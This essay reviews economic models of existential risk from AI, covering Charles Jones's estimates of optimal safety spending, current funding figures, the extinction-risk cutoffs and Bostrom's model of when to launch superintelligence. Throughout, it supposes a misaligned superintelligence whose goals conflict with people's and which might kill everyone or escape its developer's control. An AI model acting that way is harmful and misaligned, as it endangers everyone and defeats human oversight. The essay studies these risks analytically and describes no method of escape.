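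The baseline may well understate how much the first few billion dollars would reduce the risk. If spending a year of American GDP, about $31 trillion, lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, each $1 billion lowers it by about 1 in 12 million on average. At $10 million a life and 340 million Americans, $1 billion breaks even if it lowers the risk by 1 in 3.4 million. To break even, safety work would therefore have to be about four times as effective as Jones assumes, and early work could easily be. The first competent team to test whether a dangerous model can escape its developer's control surely does more good than the thousandth. Jones's formula allows for diminishing returns, but he sets its slope using an assumption about the effect of spending an entire year's GDP, so it is a very poor guide to the effect of spending $10 billion.

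The model also doesn't allow for safety work that increases risk. In a forum discussion of the paper, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, one commenter asked how much risk reduction a dollar was supposed to buy. The commenter also pointed out that many people who work on AI risk accuse others in the field of making it worse. A technique that makes AI systems easier to control may also make them easier to sell, and so speed up development. If some spending raises the risk, the average effect of a dollar could be close to zero even though the best projects are excellent.

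Another question is what the safety money should be spent on. The economist Joshua Gans, who attended the conference where Jones presented the paper, wrote in *I think we will be ok* that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence was to slow AI progress dramatically. He didn't expect that to happen, because AI is too valuable. Jones's slides list slowing down and concentrating on narrow systems, such as AI for medical research, as possible strategies.

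Jones's model doesn't fit a slowdown well, because it assumes that AI makes income grow rapidly however much people spend on safety. But if safety means slower AI, the main drawback is that people wait longer for the growth and medicine that AI would bring. Lashkari similarly noted that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how fast AI develops. The model is better suited to research, testing and security done alongside development.

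*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) points out that Jones assumes a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with ours, would harm people, without asking whether it would have any reason to. This objection is less important because anyone who doubts the harm can lower p0. It also doesn't apply to the other danger Jones describes, in which people use AI to design a virus.

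### Covid and asteroids

Jones came to the question through the Covid-19 pandemic, which killed 1.3 million Americans, with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back on economic activity to protect themselves. If people gave up that much in response to a 0.3% risk, he argues, spending a similar amount to reduce AI risk could be reasonable. He grants that the analogy has many limitations, that the pandemic was relatively short, and that nobody has shown 4% was the right amount.

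Taken literally, the comparison supports a smaller budget than Jones suggests. Four percent of GDP for a 0.3% risk is equivalent to about 13% of one year's GDP for a 1% risk. That is about 0.7% of GDP a year over 20 years, far below 5%. Even this calculation is shaky, because it requires the number of deaths the lost output prevented, and the 0.3% measures deaths that happened despite the lost output. In earlier work with two colleagues, Jones used the value of life to estimate that Americans should have been willing to pay 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether.

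Pandemic precautions also differed from AI safety spending in who benefited. Someone who stayed at home mostly protected herself and her household, and a government that bought vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier 2025), a comment on Jones's paper, suggests asteroid defence as a closer match, since a large enough asteroid could kill people everywhere and any country that deflects it protects all the others.

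She puts the chance of an asteroid devastating the United States at about 2.4 in a million per year, and guesses that NASA's programme has halved it. Over ten years, that saves about 4,000 American lives in expectation. Using a high estimate of $3 billion for the programme's total cost, the government has paid about $750,000 per life saved, less than a tenth of the value usually placed on a life. The public isn't obviously to blame, since only 9% of Americans in a 2023 Pew survey thought NASA should stay out of asteroid defence.

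A low average cost per life saved doesn't prove that Americans put a low value on avoiding extinction. If NASA found a cheap way to remove most of the danger from asteroids, that average would be low however much people were willing to pay. Chevalier allows for this kind of objection, but she still thinks the spending is probably low by the usual standard. One of her explanations is that voters find it hard to judge very small probabilities. The risk from AI is even harder to judge than the risk from asteroids, because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit.

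### Who would pay

Jones's representative person faces no free-rider problem, because everybody in the model pays the same share. In reality, one person's contribution would reduce the risk for eight billion people, but her own benefit would be tiny, so a selfish person would let others pay. The model describes what a government should do on behalf of all its citizens, but Jones doesn't say which government.

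Ord's worry about smaller countries applies here too. If the baseline describes the United States, a country with a tenth of American GDP would score 0.3 instead of 3 on the zero-spending test. Even before any correction for units, its best choice would be to spend nothing on safety and hope that the United States does.

Chevalier worries that if the United States slowed its own AI industry, other countries might do worse than free ride. Those that needed the economic gains more might speed up their own industries, which would undo some of the reduction in risk. Companies face the same temptation. Jones described it to Gilson as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each laboratory expects the others to race whatever it does and thinks it might be safer than they are, so it decides to race too. He has suggested taxing the chips that AI runs on and spending the revenue on safety research, which would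 make companies pay for some of the risk they impose on others. But a tax in one country wouldn't stop a race between countries.

### What the world spends now

Jones told Gilson that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". A New York Times column that DT Next reprinted as *Future-proofing* cites the software engineer Stephen McAleese's estimate, drawn from grant databases, that global spending on existential risk from AI was a little over $100 million in 2024. One percent of American GDP is about 3,000 times as much.

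Philanthropic funding for AI safety has grown quickly since then. The figures in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running list of donors, add up to about $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026, though some money is counted twice. More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. The 2026 total is about 0.006% of American GDP.

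These totals leave out government spending and AI companies' spending on their own safety teams. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a study of the field's funding and research, concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. The total also depends on what counts as safety. In September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion to help defend critical services against cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). Some of that money might make an AI-caused disaster less likely, but most of it would be worth spending for ordinary security reasons. The omissions hardly affect the comparison with Jones's figures, because even $10 billion a year would be only about 0.03% of American GDP.

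Lashkari put American spending on climate change at 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP and investment in AI at about 1%. Spending 1% of GDP on AI safety would therefore have roughly equaled total American investment in AI at the time.

Researchers would probably struggle to use $310 billion a year soon. At $1 million per researcher, including computers and support staff, it would pay for 310,000 people, and training them would take years. Some of the money could go to computing power. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) reports a pledge worth about $50 million a year, which is large for the field but far below Jones's numbers. In August 2025, Jones ended a talk with a lower figure, saying that $100 billion, or a third of 1% of GDP, was straightforward to justify.

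Donors may soon test how much money the field can absorb. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that a further $40 billion a year depends on the stock-market listings of two AI companies. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, cites an estimate of $37 billion to $100 billion a year in potential giving to many kinds of causes. He built a model to estimate how much of this would reach AI safety and how much the field could use well.

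In a 2026 article for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, which 冷眸 (2026) translated into Chinese as *AI与我们的经济未来*, Jones again argues for spending money to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. According to a disclosure note with the article, Anthropic approached him about a job after he had finished writing it, and he has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of the company since 30 June 2026.

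## Jones's model of how much extinction risk to accept

In his spending model, Jones assumes that someone will build advanced AI. His earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024), is about whether to use it at all. He imagines a technology that would either make everyone much richer or kill them, and works out the largest risk worth taking for it. People in the paper can accept or refuse this gamble, but they can't spend money to make it safer.

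The paper contains two models. In the simpler one, AI brings only wealth, and people choose how many years to run it. In the more detailed one, people decide once and permanently whether to use AI, which may also lengthen their lives. If extra consumption loses value quickly as people get richer, the acceptable extinction risk is about 2% to 5% when AI brings only fast growth and above 25% when it also halves the death rate.

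### How long to run AI

In the 2023 working paper, Jones supposes that consumption grows at a rate g while AI is running, and that AI has a chance δ of killing everyone each year it runs. He sets g at 10%, which is very generous. As Jones (2025) said in *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, American incomes have grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and neither electricity nor the internet changed that trend. He tries values of 1% and 2% for δ, which he calls "completely made up".

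Running AI for T years multiplies consumption by e^(gT). Humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), so the extinction risk p for the whole run is 1 − e^(−δT). Jones simplifies by assuming that all the growth and risk arrive at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount every year forever.

One more year of AI adds 10% to everybody's consumption. It also adds a 1% chance of losing everything. Since a year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption, that 1% chance costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption, and at today's incomes the extra year is a good deal. But richer people get less out of an extra dollar, so it takes more dollars to make up for a lost year of life. The cost of the risk therefore rises as AI makes people richer, and they should switch it off when the cost has caught up with the benefit:

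v(c) = g/δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, people should run AI until v(c) has risen from 6 to 10.

How rich they are by then depends on γ, the curvature in consumption. When γ = 1, well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, which economists call log utility. With today's consumption set to one, v = 6 + log c. For v to reach 10, log c must be 4, so consumption must rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At 10% growth that takes 40 years, over which a 1% annual risk of extinction adds up to 33%. In the model, people with log utility should accept that risk to become about 55 times richer.

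When γ = 2, v = 7c − 1, so v reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57%. That takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% risk of extinction. When γ = 3, the best run lasts 2.4 years and the risk is about 2%.

If growth is 10% and the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ is only 5. A year of life is already worth six years of consumption, which is more than this ratio, so people should stop at once, even with log utility. The same happens at a 1% yearly risk if AI raises growth to 5% instead of 10%. AI is worth starting only if the yearly risk is less than a sixth of the growth rate, or about 1.7% when growth is 10%.

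The result for log utility also changes quickly on the safe side of that line. At a yearly risk of 1.5%, people with log utility should run AI for about seven years and accept a total risk of about 10%. At 0.5%, they should run it for 140 years and accept a total risk of 50%. A lower yearly risk therefore raises the total risk they should accept, because they would run AI for much longer.

In this model, the number of people the planner counts and the planner's discount rate scale the gain and the loss equally, so neither affects how long the planner would run AI. A selfish person alive today would run it for as long as a planner who cared about every future generation.

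That agreement depends on the artificial timing. In a forum post extending the model, Houlden (2024) lets the risk build up year by year and the economy keep growing at 2% when AI is off. With γ just above 1, the best length of time to run AI then falls from 37 years to 15, because people have less reason to gamble when they will get richer anyway. The shorter run cuts the total extinction risk from about 31% to 14%.

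### Why infinite wealth buys so little tolerance

In Jones's richer model, deploying AI carries a single extinction risk p, and everyone learns the outcome immediately. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and the mortality hazard m0 is 1%. Let U0 be the total discounted well-being that people can expect without AI, and U1 what they can expect if AI succeeds. Deploying AI is worthwhile when (1 − p)U1 is greater than U0, so the cutoff is

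p* = 1 − U0/U1

Jones calculated how much extinction risk to accept for AI that raises growth to 10% and for a singularity, a runaway acceleration that he models as immediate infinite consumption. He did each calculation twice, first with mortality unchanged and then with it halved.

| γ | 10% growth, hazard stays at 1% | Infinite consumption, hazard stays at 1% | 10% growth, hazard falls to 0.5% | Infinite consumption, hazard falls to 0.5% |
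|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

It may seem odd that people should refuse infinite wealth because of a 3% or 8% chance of death. The reason is the ceiling on utility. When γ = 2, the utility of a year is

u(c) = 7 − 1/c

which is 6 at today's consumption and can never pass 7. Any γ above 1 gives a ceiling of this kind, because the term that depends on consumption is negative and fades away as people get richer.

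If people would stay at today's living standard forever without AI, they would be choosing between a certain 6 and a gamble on 7. The gamble would be worth taking up to an extinction risk of 1/7, or about 14%. But without AI they would still get 2% richer each year, and with Jones's discounting this ordinary growth delivers half of the possible gain, which halves the cutoff to 7.1%. When γ = 3, the ceiling is only 6.5 and ordinary growth delivers two-thirds of the gain, so the cutoff is a third of 1/13, or 2.6%.

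Growth of 10% a year brings people close to the ceiling on utility within a couple of decades, so it is worth nearly as much as a singularity. Jones made the same point to SIEPR, adding that "we're all going to be as rich as Bill Gates."

If γ is 1 or below, utility has no ceiling, so infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this "unappealing" and notes that much of the economics literature focuses on values above 1. It is reasonable to reject a value of γ because it leads to an unattractive conclusion, but that is a judgment about what people ought to accept, not evidence of the γ they have.

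The exact value of γ matters most between 1 and 2, where Jones reports results only for 1.01. Putting γ = 1.5 into his formula gives a cutoff of about 10% for fast growth and 17% for a singularity, with mortality unchanged. Tolerance therefore declines steeply over this range rather than collapsing as soon as γ passes 1, and people could easily disagree about which value in the range is right.

Jones suspects that the people building AI may sit towards the low end of that range. In slides from 2025, Jones put a question beside the 33% result: "Maybe entrepreneurs are not very risk averse?" If so, a company's founders could believe sincerely that a gamble is worth taking while most of the people exposed to it would refuse. (Income matters as well, since poorer people gain more from growth.)

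*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model where the danger builds up as the economy grows. If curvature is above 1, the planner should tolerate very little extinction risk, however much AI accelerates growth. If it is 1 or below, the tolerable risk is much larger and depends more on how fast the economy grows.

Houlden passes on a point from the economist Philip Trammell that the ceiling on what a rich person can get out of life depends on what there is to buy. Someone with infinite wealth a thousand years ago could not have bought antibiotics or recorded music. New products may therefore raise the ceiling over time. If a singularity raised it from seven to eight, the cutoff for γ = 2 would rise from 7.1% to about 19%. Jones's low cutoffs for wealth depend both on rapidly diminishing returns to today's goods and on AI not inventing much that is better in kind.

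### Trading lives for lives

If AI halves the mortality hazard from 1% to 0.5% a year, life expectancy doubles from 100 years to 200. With 10% growth, the highest extinction risk worth accepting then rises from 4.9% to 29.0% for γ = 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% for γ = 3. Even people who would accept very little risk for money alone should therefore accept a chance of extinction greater than one in four.

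Jones explains this by saying that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". Suppose a woman has a 1% chance of dying from disease each year, and AI would cut that to 0.5% but add a 0.5% yearly chance of killing everyone. Her chance of being alive in 40 years is 67% either way. If she only wants to stay alive, she has no reason to prefer either. In his slides, Jones writes that each person "dies from cancer or dies from A.I." and that only the total risk matters.

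Wealth can't offset the risk as directly, because utility levels off as wealth grows. A summary of Jones's 2023 lecture for Markus' Academy, an online series based at Princeton, describes the change as trading off "lives vs lives" instead of "lives vs consumption".

In the richer model the extinction risk comes all at once, at the start, while the benefit is spread over a long life. Impatience then matters. Leave consumption aside and let ρ be 1%. A life with a hazard of 1% lasts 100 years on average but is worth only 50 years at full weight, because the later years count for less. A life with a hazard of 0.5% lasts 200 years on average and is worth about 67. The gamble breaks even when

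(1 − p) × 66.7 = 50

which gives p = 25%. For any hazards and any rate of impatience, the same reasoning gives

p* = (m0 − m1)/(ρ + m0)

If the person did not discount future years, doubling her life expectancy would justify a 50% risk. If she discounted them at 3% a year, it would justify a 12.5% risk. Raising her life expectancy from 40 years to Bostrom's 1,400, with no discounting, would justify a risk of about 97%.

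This short formula accounts for nearly all of Jones's result. If AI halved the death rate but left growth at 2%, the cutoff for γ = 2 would be 25.8%. Raising growth to 10% adds only about three percentage points, which brings the cutoff to 29%. The result therefore depends much more on whether AI would halve the death rate than on Jones's growth forecast.

The cutoff also depends on the starting hazard. If m0 is 2.5%, to match the 40 remaining years in Jones's life-year calculation, and AI halves it, the cutoff for γ = 2 rises to 40%. People with less time left lose less if AI causes extinction. The gain in life expectancy, from 40 years to 80, is smaller than in Jones's version, but it comes sooner, so impatience reduces its value less.

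All these calculations assume that, apart from a discount for impatience, a person's hundred-and-fiftieth year is worth as much to her as her fiftieth. If the value of each additional year fell sharply as she lived longer, the extra century would be worth less and she should accept less risk for it.

### Whom the planner counts

The richer model is not strictly about the present generation, since its planner also counts people born later. If b is the birth rate and m the mortality hazard, the population grows at b − m, and total well-being is

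U = N0 × ∫ e^(−(ρ − b + m)t) u(c_t) dt

where N0 is the number of people alive at the start and ρ − b is Jones's 1%.

If b is zero, nobody born later counts, and e^(−mt) is the chance that a person alive today is still alive in t years. The integral is then that person's expected well-being, discounted at ρ, and N0 cancels out of the cutoff. With b = 0 and ρ = 1%, every number in Jones's table is the correct answer for a living person who cares only about herself.

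For a planner with ρ = 2% and a birth rate of 1%, the numbers are the same, but part of the benefit of AI is different. Without AI, births and deaths balance and the population stays constant. When AI halves the hazard and the birth rate stays the same, the population grows by 0.5% a year. Some of the 29.0% then comes from valuing the creation of more people, which a calculation that counts only people alive today leaves out.

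This difference becomes very important when Jones lowers the discount rate, reducing ρ − b from 1% to −0.45% to see what happens when people put more weight on the future. If AI brings a singularity but doesn't change mortality, the cutoffs fall from 7.1% to 3.1% for γ = 2 and from 2.6% to 0.9% for γ = 3. They fall because people have more future to lose, and infinite wealth can improve that future by only a limited amount. As the effective discount rate, ρ − b + m, approaches zero, the acceptable risk also approaches zero.

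If AI also halves the hazard, the cutoffs rise to 91.2% and 91.0%. A planner who cares more about the future should then accept a roughly 90% risk of extinction. The effective discount rate is 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it, so the future is worth about 182 years at full weight without AI and 2,000 years with it (one divided by each rate). Because the future with AI is worth about eleven times as much, the gamble is worth taking even if the chance of survival is only about one in eleven.

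Someone alive today could hardly hold the preferences behind this result. With b = 0, ρ would have to be −0.45%, so she would value later years of her life more than earlier ones. A more natural reading is that ρ is about zero and b is 0.45%, which means that everyone ever born counts equally. But then deaths outnumber births, and the population shrinks by only 0.05% a year with AI, compared with 0.55% a year without it, until almost nobody is left. The decline without AI is largely why the planner accepts a 91% risk of extinction.

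For a single living person with no impatience, halving the hazard from 1% to 0.5% justifies accepting a risk of roughly 52% when γ = 2. That is still enormous, but far below 91%. The 91% figure is relevant to debates about longtermism and population growth, but it is not the risk that patient people alive today should accept.

Jones anticipated part of this problem. He worried that with a constant birth rate, lower mortality would make the population grow faster permanently, so he offered another example to show that his point didn't depend on this effect. In that example, a fixed number of people are born each year and all live to the same age. Doubling lifespans doubles the steady population, so a planner who doesn't discount should accept a risk of up to 50%. This confirms that a planner can care about the future and still accept a large risk, but it doesn't support a number like 91%.

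A later version of the paper handles discounting more cleanly by using two rates. As Houlden describes it, the planner applies one to future generations, and individuals apply the other to their own later years. In Houlden's example, people discount their own lives by 1% a year and AI doubles a life expectancy of 100 years. The cutoff is then 25%, the same as the short formula gives. Jones says in his 2025 slides that people should still be willing to take large risks for lower mortality even if the social discount rate falls to zero.

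### What the cutoffs leave out

Jones's planner treats a disaster that is certain to kill 10% of the population as equally bad as a 10% chance that everyone dies, because either way each person has a 10% chance of dying. Jones acknowledges that many people feel the two are not equivalent, and that taking this view seriously could lead to lower cutoffs.

The equivalence is exact for someone who cares only about her own survival, but it begins to fail once she cares about her children. Growiec and Prettner (2025) point out that people can partly or even fully hedge against their own deaths by having descendants, depending on how the model treats altruism, but nobody can hedge against extinction this way. A mother might accept a 5% risk to her own life for a new treatment but refuse the same risk if her children would die with her. Because she and her children are alive today, a calculation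 limited to the present generation has to include that preference if it counts what people want as well as how long they live.

The models also assume that the benefits of AI arrive immediately. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that faster growth will probably take longer to arrive because of "weak links", tasks that machines still can't do and that hold back everything else. He adds that weak links may make the dangers arrive sooner, since a bad actor could use AI that is superhuman only at software to break into a virology laboratory or the financial system. If people face the extinction risk now but get faster growth and longer lives only after 20 years, the cutoff for γ = 2 falls from 29% to about 21%.

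Leaving out delay limits the use of the cutoffs more than any other omission. In the richer model, people must deploy AI now or never. Jones says that it may be better to wait while safety work lowers the risk, and that his calculations apply once waiting no longer helps. A cutoff of 29% therefore means that deploying AI with a smaller risk is better than never having it, but waiting for the risk to fall further may be better still.

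In Jones's model, even a small reduction in extinction risk can justify waiting. With γ = 2, 10% growth and a halved mortality hazard, consider the case where AI today would carry a 10% extinction risk. During a year's delay, a few people die before AI arrives and everyone else has to wait for its benefits. The delay is still worthwhile if it lowers the risk to about 9.5%. If the risk today is 20%, a year's work needs to lower it by only a quarter of a percentage point, because riskier AI is worth less and people lose less by postponing it. Someone can therefore prefer a 20% risk to a world without AI and still have good reason to wait.

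Houlden added a six-month pause to the simpler model, where AI brings wealth but no extra years of life. He assumed that AI would raise growth to 30% and that the pause would lower the yearly extinction risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. In most cases the pause made people slightly worse off. It helped only when curvature was fairly low and either the discount rate was low or the pause cut risk by the larger amount. The pause raised the value of the future by 3.3% in the best case and lowered it by around 0.4% in the cases where it did harm.

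In August 2025, Houlden reported a coding error in his first estimates of the ideal length of a pause. The corrected estimates do include cases where pausing is best. Even the six-month results depend on a guess about how much danger the pause would remove. By the same reasoning, someone can favour a pause if they expect half a year of research to remove a tenth of the danger, but should oppose one if they expect it to remove none.

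## Bostrom's case for launching superintelligence within present lifetimes

Bostrom starts with the same now-or-never choice as Jones's more detailed model, then adds the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. He argues that, for people alive today, a high extinction risk is often worth accepting, and that waiting more than a few years usually reduces their life expectancy.

Bostrom doesn't define superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can), because his argument doesn't depend on the boundary between them. He also leaves out what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as whether digital minds have moral status or whether we live in a simulation.

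### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom objects when writers compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, because the comparison implies that people would be safe if they didn't play. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". About 170,000 people die every day, and without a radical advance in medicine nearly everyone now alive will be dead within a century.

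Bostrom thinks a better comparison is a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. Without it, the patient might live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation could kill him immediately, but if it works, he gets many more years in better health. He could also wait for a more skilful surgeon and risk dying first. Superintelligence is like the operation because Bostrom expects it could cure diseases and return old people to youthful health.

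The analogy gets the relative gain in lifespan about right. A patient with four months to live who could have nearly 12 years would gain about 35 times their remaining life, as would someone with 40 years left who could have 1,400. But the analogy exaggerates the urgency. The patient would probably die during a one-year delay, while fewer than one in a hundred of the people now alive would. The analogy therefore supports Bostrom's case for launching more than it supports launching soon.

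It also leaves out consent. Jan Kulveit, a commenter on the forum version of the paper, objected that a patient decides for himself, whereas this analysis treats the timing as a matter for a social planner who adds up years of life. Bostrom answered that an analyst can inform a choice without making it, and that the real decision will probably come from processes that are far from ideal anyway. (A failed operation also leaves everybody except the patient alive, which a failed launch might not.)

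### Launch now or never

Bostrom gets his figure of 40 remaining years by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounding the answer. With the 1,400 years that he expects if superintelligence succeeds, launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any extinction risk p below 97%. Life might also get better as well as longer. If q0 is the quality of a year of life without superintelligence and q1 the quality with it, the cutoff is

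p* = 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0)

where m0 and m1 are the yearly death rates before and after. Bostrom applies this formula to life expectancies of 60 and 1,400 years. The middle row of the table applies it to 200 years.

| Life expectancy if AI succeeds | Life equally good | Life twice as good | Life ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| 200 years | 80.0% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
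| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

Under this model, a very dangerous launch would be worthwhile even if people expected far fewer than 1,400 years of life. But Bostrom says few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, so in his later models extra years are worth less as a life gets longer.

Bostrom writes in the paper that it is "clear" that developing superintelligence reasonably soon would raise our life expectancy, but in the forum version he says only that it is "plausible". "Plausible" seems more accurate, since the calculation assumes the medicine will work.

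The 97% refers to the chance that AI kills everyone, not the chance that its goals conflict with ours. Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might leave some or all people alive. If so, the tolerable chance of misalignment would be higher, perhaps up to 100% on his assumptions.

Bostrom also lets p stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. One commenter noticed that, under the model, killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would then be justified. Bostrom replied that he never meant to call a 97% risk "acceptable". The model shows only that launching superintelligence raises life expectancy at risks up to that level, and it ignores how the years are distributed. He added that killing people in a lottery might be wrong for reasons that don't apply to allowing technological progress, even if the expected years were the same.

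### How long to wait

In Bostrom's timing model, safety research cuts the extinction risk by a fixed percentage every year while ordinary causes keep killing people. If the launch happens after t years, expected remaining life is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0t))/m0 + e^(−m0t) × (1 − p0e^(−rt))/m1

The first part counts the years that people live while they wait. The second multiplies the chance of surviving the wait by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Here p0 is the extinction risk today, and r is the rate at which research reduces it. This is a continuous rate, so a cut of 10% a year corresponds to an r of about 0.105. The best delay is

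t* = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

or zero if this comes out negative.

In the model, further waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk has fallen to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r). If researchers remove 10% of the remaining risk each year, that threshold is 18.6%. A risk that starts at 20% takes eight months to fall that far, and one that starts at 50% takes 9.4 years. In the 50% case, waiting until the risk reaches the threshold raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910, even though about a fifth of the people now alive die before the launch.

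The same formula gives these delays:

| Danger removed each year | Launch once the risk is below | Delay if the risk is 20% today | If it is 50% | If it is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93.4% | none | none | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69.3% | none | none | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |
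| 99% | 0.5% | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years |

Apart from rounding, all but one of these delays match those in the forum version of the paper. For a 95% risk and 1% yearly progress, Bostrom's table gives 14.3 years instead of 31.4. A commenter who reimplemented the model found the same discrepancy. This looks like a copying error, because 14.3 years is the correct delay for an 80% risk, which is in the adjacent column.

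The correct figure fits the paper's explanation better. In the last column, the delay is longest when progress is slow but not negligible. If researchers remove 90% of the danger every year, the risk soon becomes small and people have little reason to keep waiting. If they remove only 0.1%, waiting helps so little that people are better off taking the risk while they are still alive. Long delays make sense only between these extremes, and only when the initial risk is very high. If the risk is 99% and research never reduces it, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

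One commenter suspected that the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years drove the results, and said that with a million or a billion years, immediate launch would be the best choice in the model in all but extreme cases. Bostrom agreed that he had picked 1,400 "somewhat arbitrarily", but said that his later models, in which people discount later years and value extra years less, don't give that result.

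In the basic timing model, with a 50% risk and 10% yearly progress, an infinite life expectancy would shorten the best delay only from 9.4 years to 9.1. Once the prize is enormous, people want the best chance of reaching it. That chance depends on the risks of dying during the wait and from the launch, and a bigger prize changes neither. For the same reason, making life after AI thousands of times better would hardly change the timing compared with making it ten times better.

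A small gain in lifespan changes the best waiting time much more. If AI added only 20 years of life, people facing a 20% risk and 10% yearly progress should wait almost 11 years instead of eight months. They would lose less by missing the extra years, but they could still lose the 40 years they already have left.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) has a similar structure but maximises the chance that humanity realises its potential. In this model, people should wait until the yearly proportional gain in the chance of a safe launch has fallen to the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. Individual deaths don't count against waiting. Suppose the launch carried a 10% risk and other dangers had a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year. Waiting would be worthwhile if a year of research removed just 1% of the launch risk, compared with about 20% in Bostrom's model.

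### The death rate in the timing model

Much of that 20% comes from Bostrom's simplifying assumption that the death rate is constant. To give people 40 more years on average, he has to set m0 at 2.5% a year. But his 170,000 deaths a day add up to about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. Today's rate is lower because most people now alive are fairly young and their deaths are decades away. The constant rate moves many of those deaths earlier, so 12% of the people now alive die within five years in the model, compared with about 4% at today's rate.

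This matters a lot for timing, because the main harm of a short delay is that some people die during it. It doesn't affect the 97% cutoff, which depends only on the average number of years people have left.

Suppose that launching today would carry a 10% risk, and 1,000 people consider waiting a year. At a death rate of 2.5%, 25 of them die during the year, and on average 22.5 of those would have survived a launch. Safety work has to save almost as many people to make up for this, so it has to remove about 22% of the danger. At today's death rate, only 7.5 people die, and safety work has to remove only about 6%. (These are continuous rates. The equivalent yearly cuts are 19.6% and 5.9%.)

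A death rate of 0.75% can't stay constant either, since people would then have 133 years left. A simple way to respect both facts is to start the rate at 0.75% and let it rise by about 0.063 percentage points a year, which also gives an average of 40 years. The best delays then change as follows:

| Risk today | Danger removed each year | Delay at a constant 2.5% | Delay at a rising death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
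| 5% | 10% | none | none |
| 5% | 50% | 7 months | 2.1 years |
| 10% | 10% | none | 2.8 years |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 7.0 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 50% | 1% | none | 4.8 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 13.2 years |
| 95% | 1% | 31.4 years | 29.9 years |

Short delays become much longer, but the 31-year delay hardly changes because the death rate has risen past 2.5% by then. This often overturns Bostrom's advice to launch immediately at moderate risks, but not his conclusion that people should rarely wait for many decades.

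The chance that war or a pandemic might kill people while they wait could justify assuming a slightly higher death rate. On Ord's estimates, nuclear war and engineered pandemics together would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

The correction has less effect when people discount later years, because impatience gives them another reason to hurry. With 3% discounting and a life after AI that is twice as good, it lowers the safety progress needed to justify any delay at a 10% risk from about 34% a year to about 18%, which would still be hard for safety research to achieve.

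No commenters on the forum version raised this problem, so Bostrom did not answer it there. He did advise readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

### A pause once the system exists

The model so far assumes that people could launch superintelligence today. Since they can't, Bostrom divides the wait into the time until AGI exists and then any deliberate pause before large-scale use. He expects safety research to speed up at the start of the pause, because researchers can then probe the real system under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to help with the research. Before that, they can study only weaker systems and develop methods that they hope will carry over.

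He calls this a "safety windfall". It can't last, because researchers solve the easier problems first. In one of his eight scenarios, the system already exists and progress slows down like this:

| Stage of the pause | Length | Danger removed per year | Share of the original risk left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very rapid progress | 3.6 months | 70% | 70% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 52% |
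| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 40% |
| Very slow progress | no limit | 2% | keeps falling slowly |

This model also discounts later years at 3%, assumes life after AI is twice as good, and gives each extra year slightly less value as a life gets longer. The best pause is 3.6 months if the risk is 5% when the system first exists, 1.3 years if the risk is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if the risk is 80% or more.

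The risk is still high after these pauses. An initial risk of 50% falls to 26% after 1.3 years, and one of 80% falls to 32% after 6.3 years. Launching is nevertheless the best choice in the model at that point, because further research would reduce the risk too slowly to justify the deaths and the delay.

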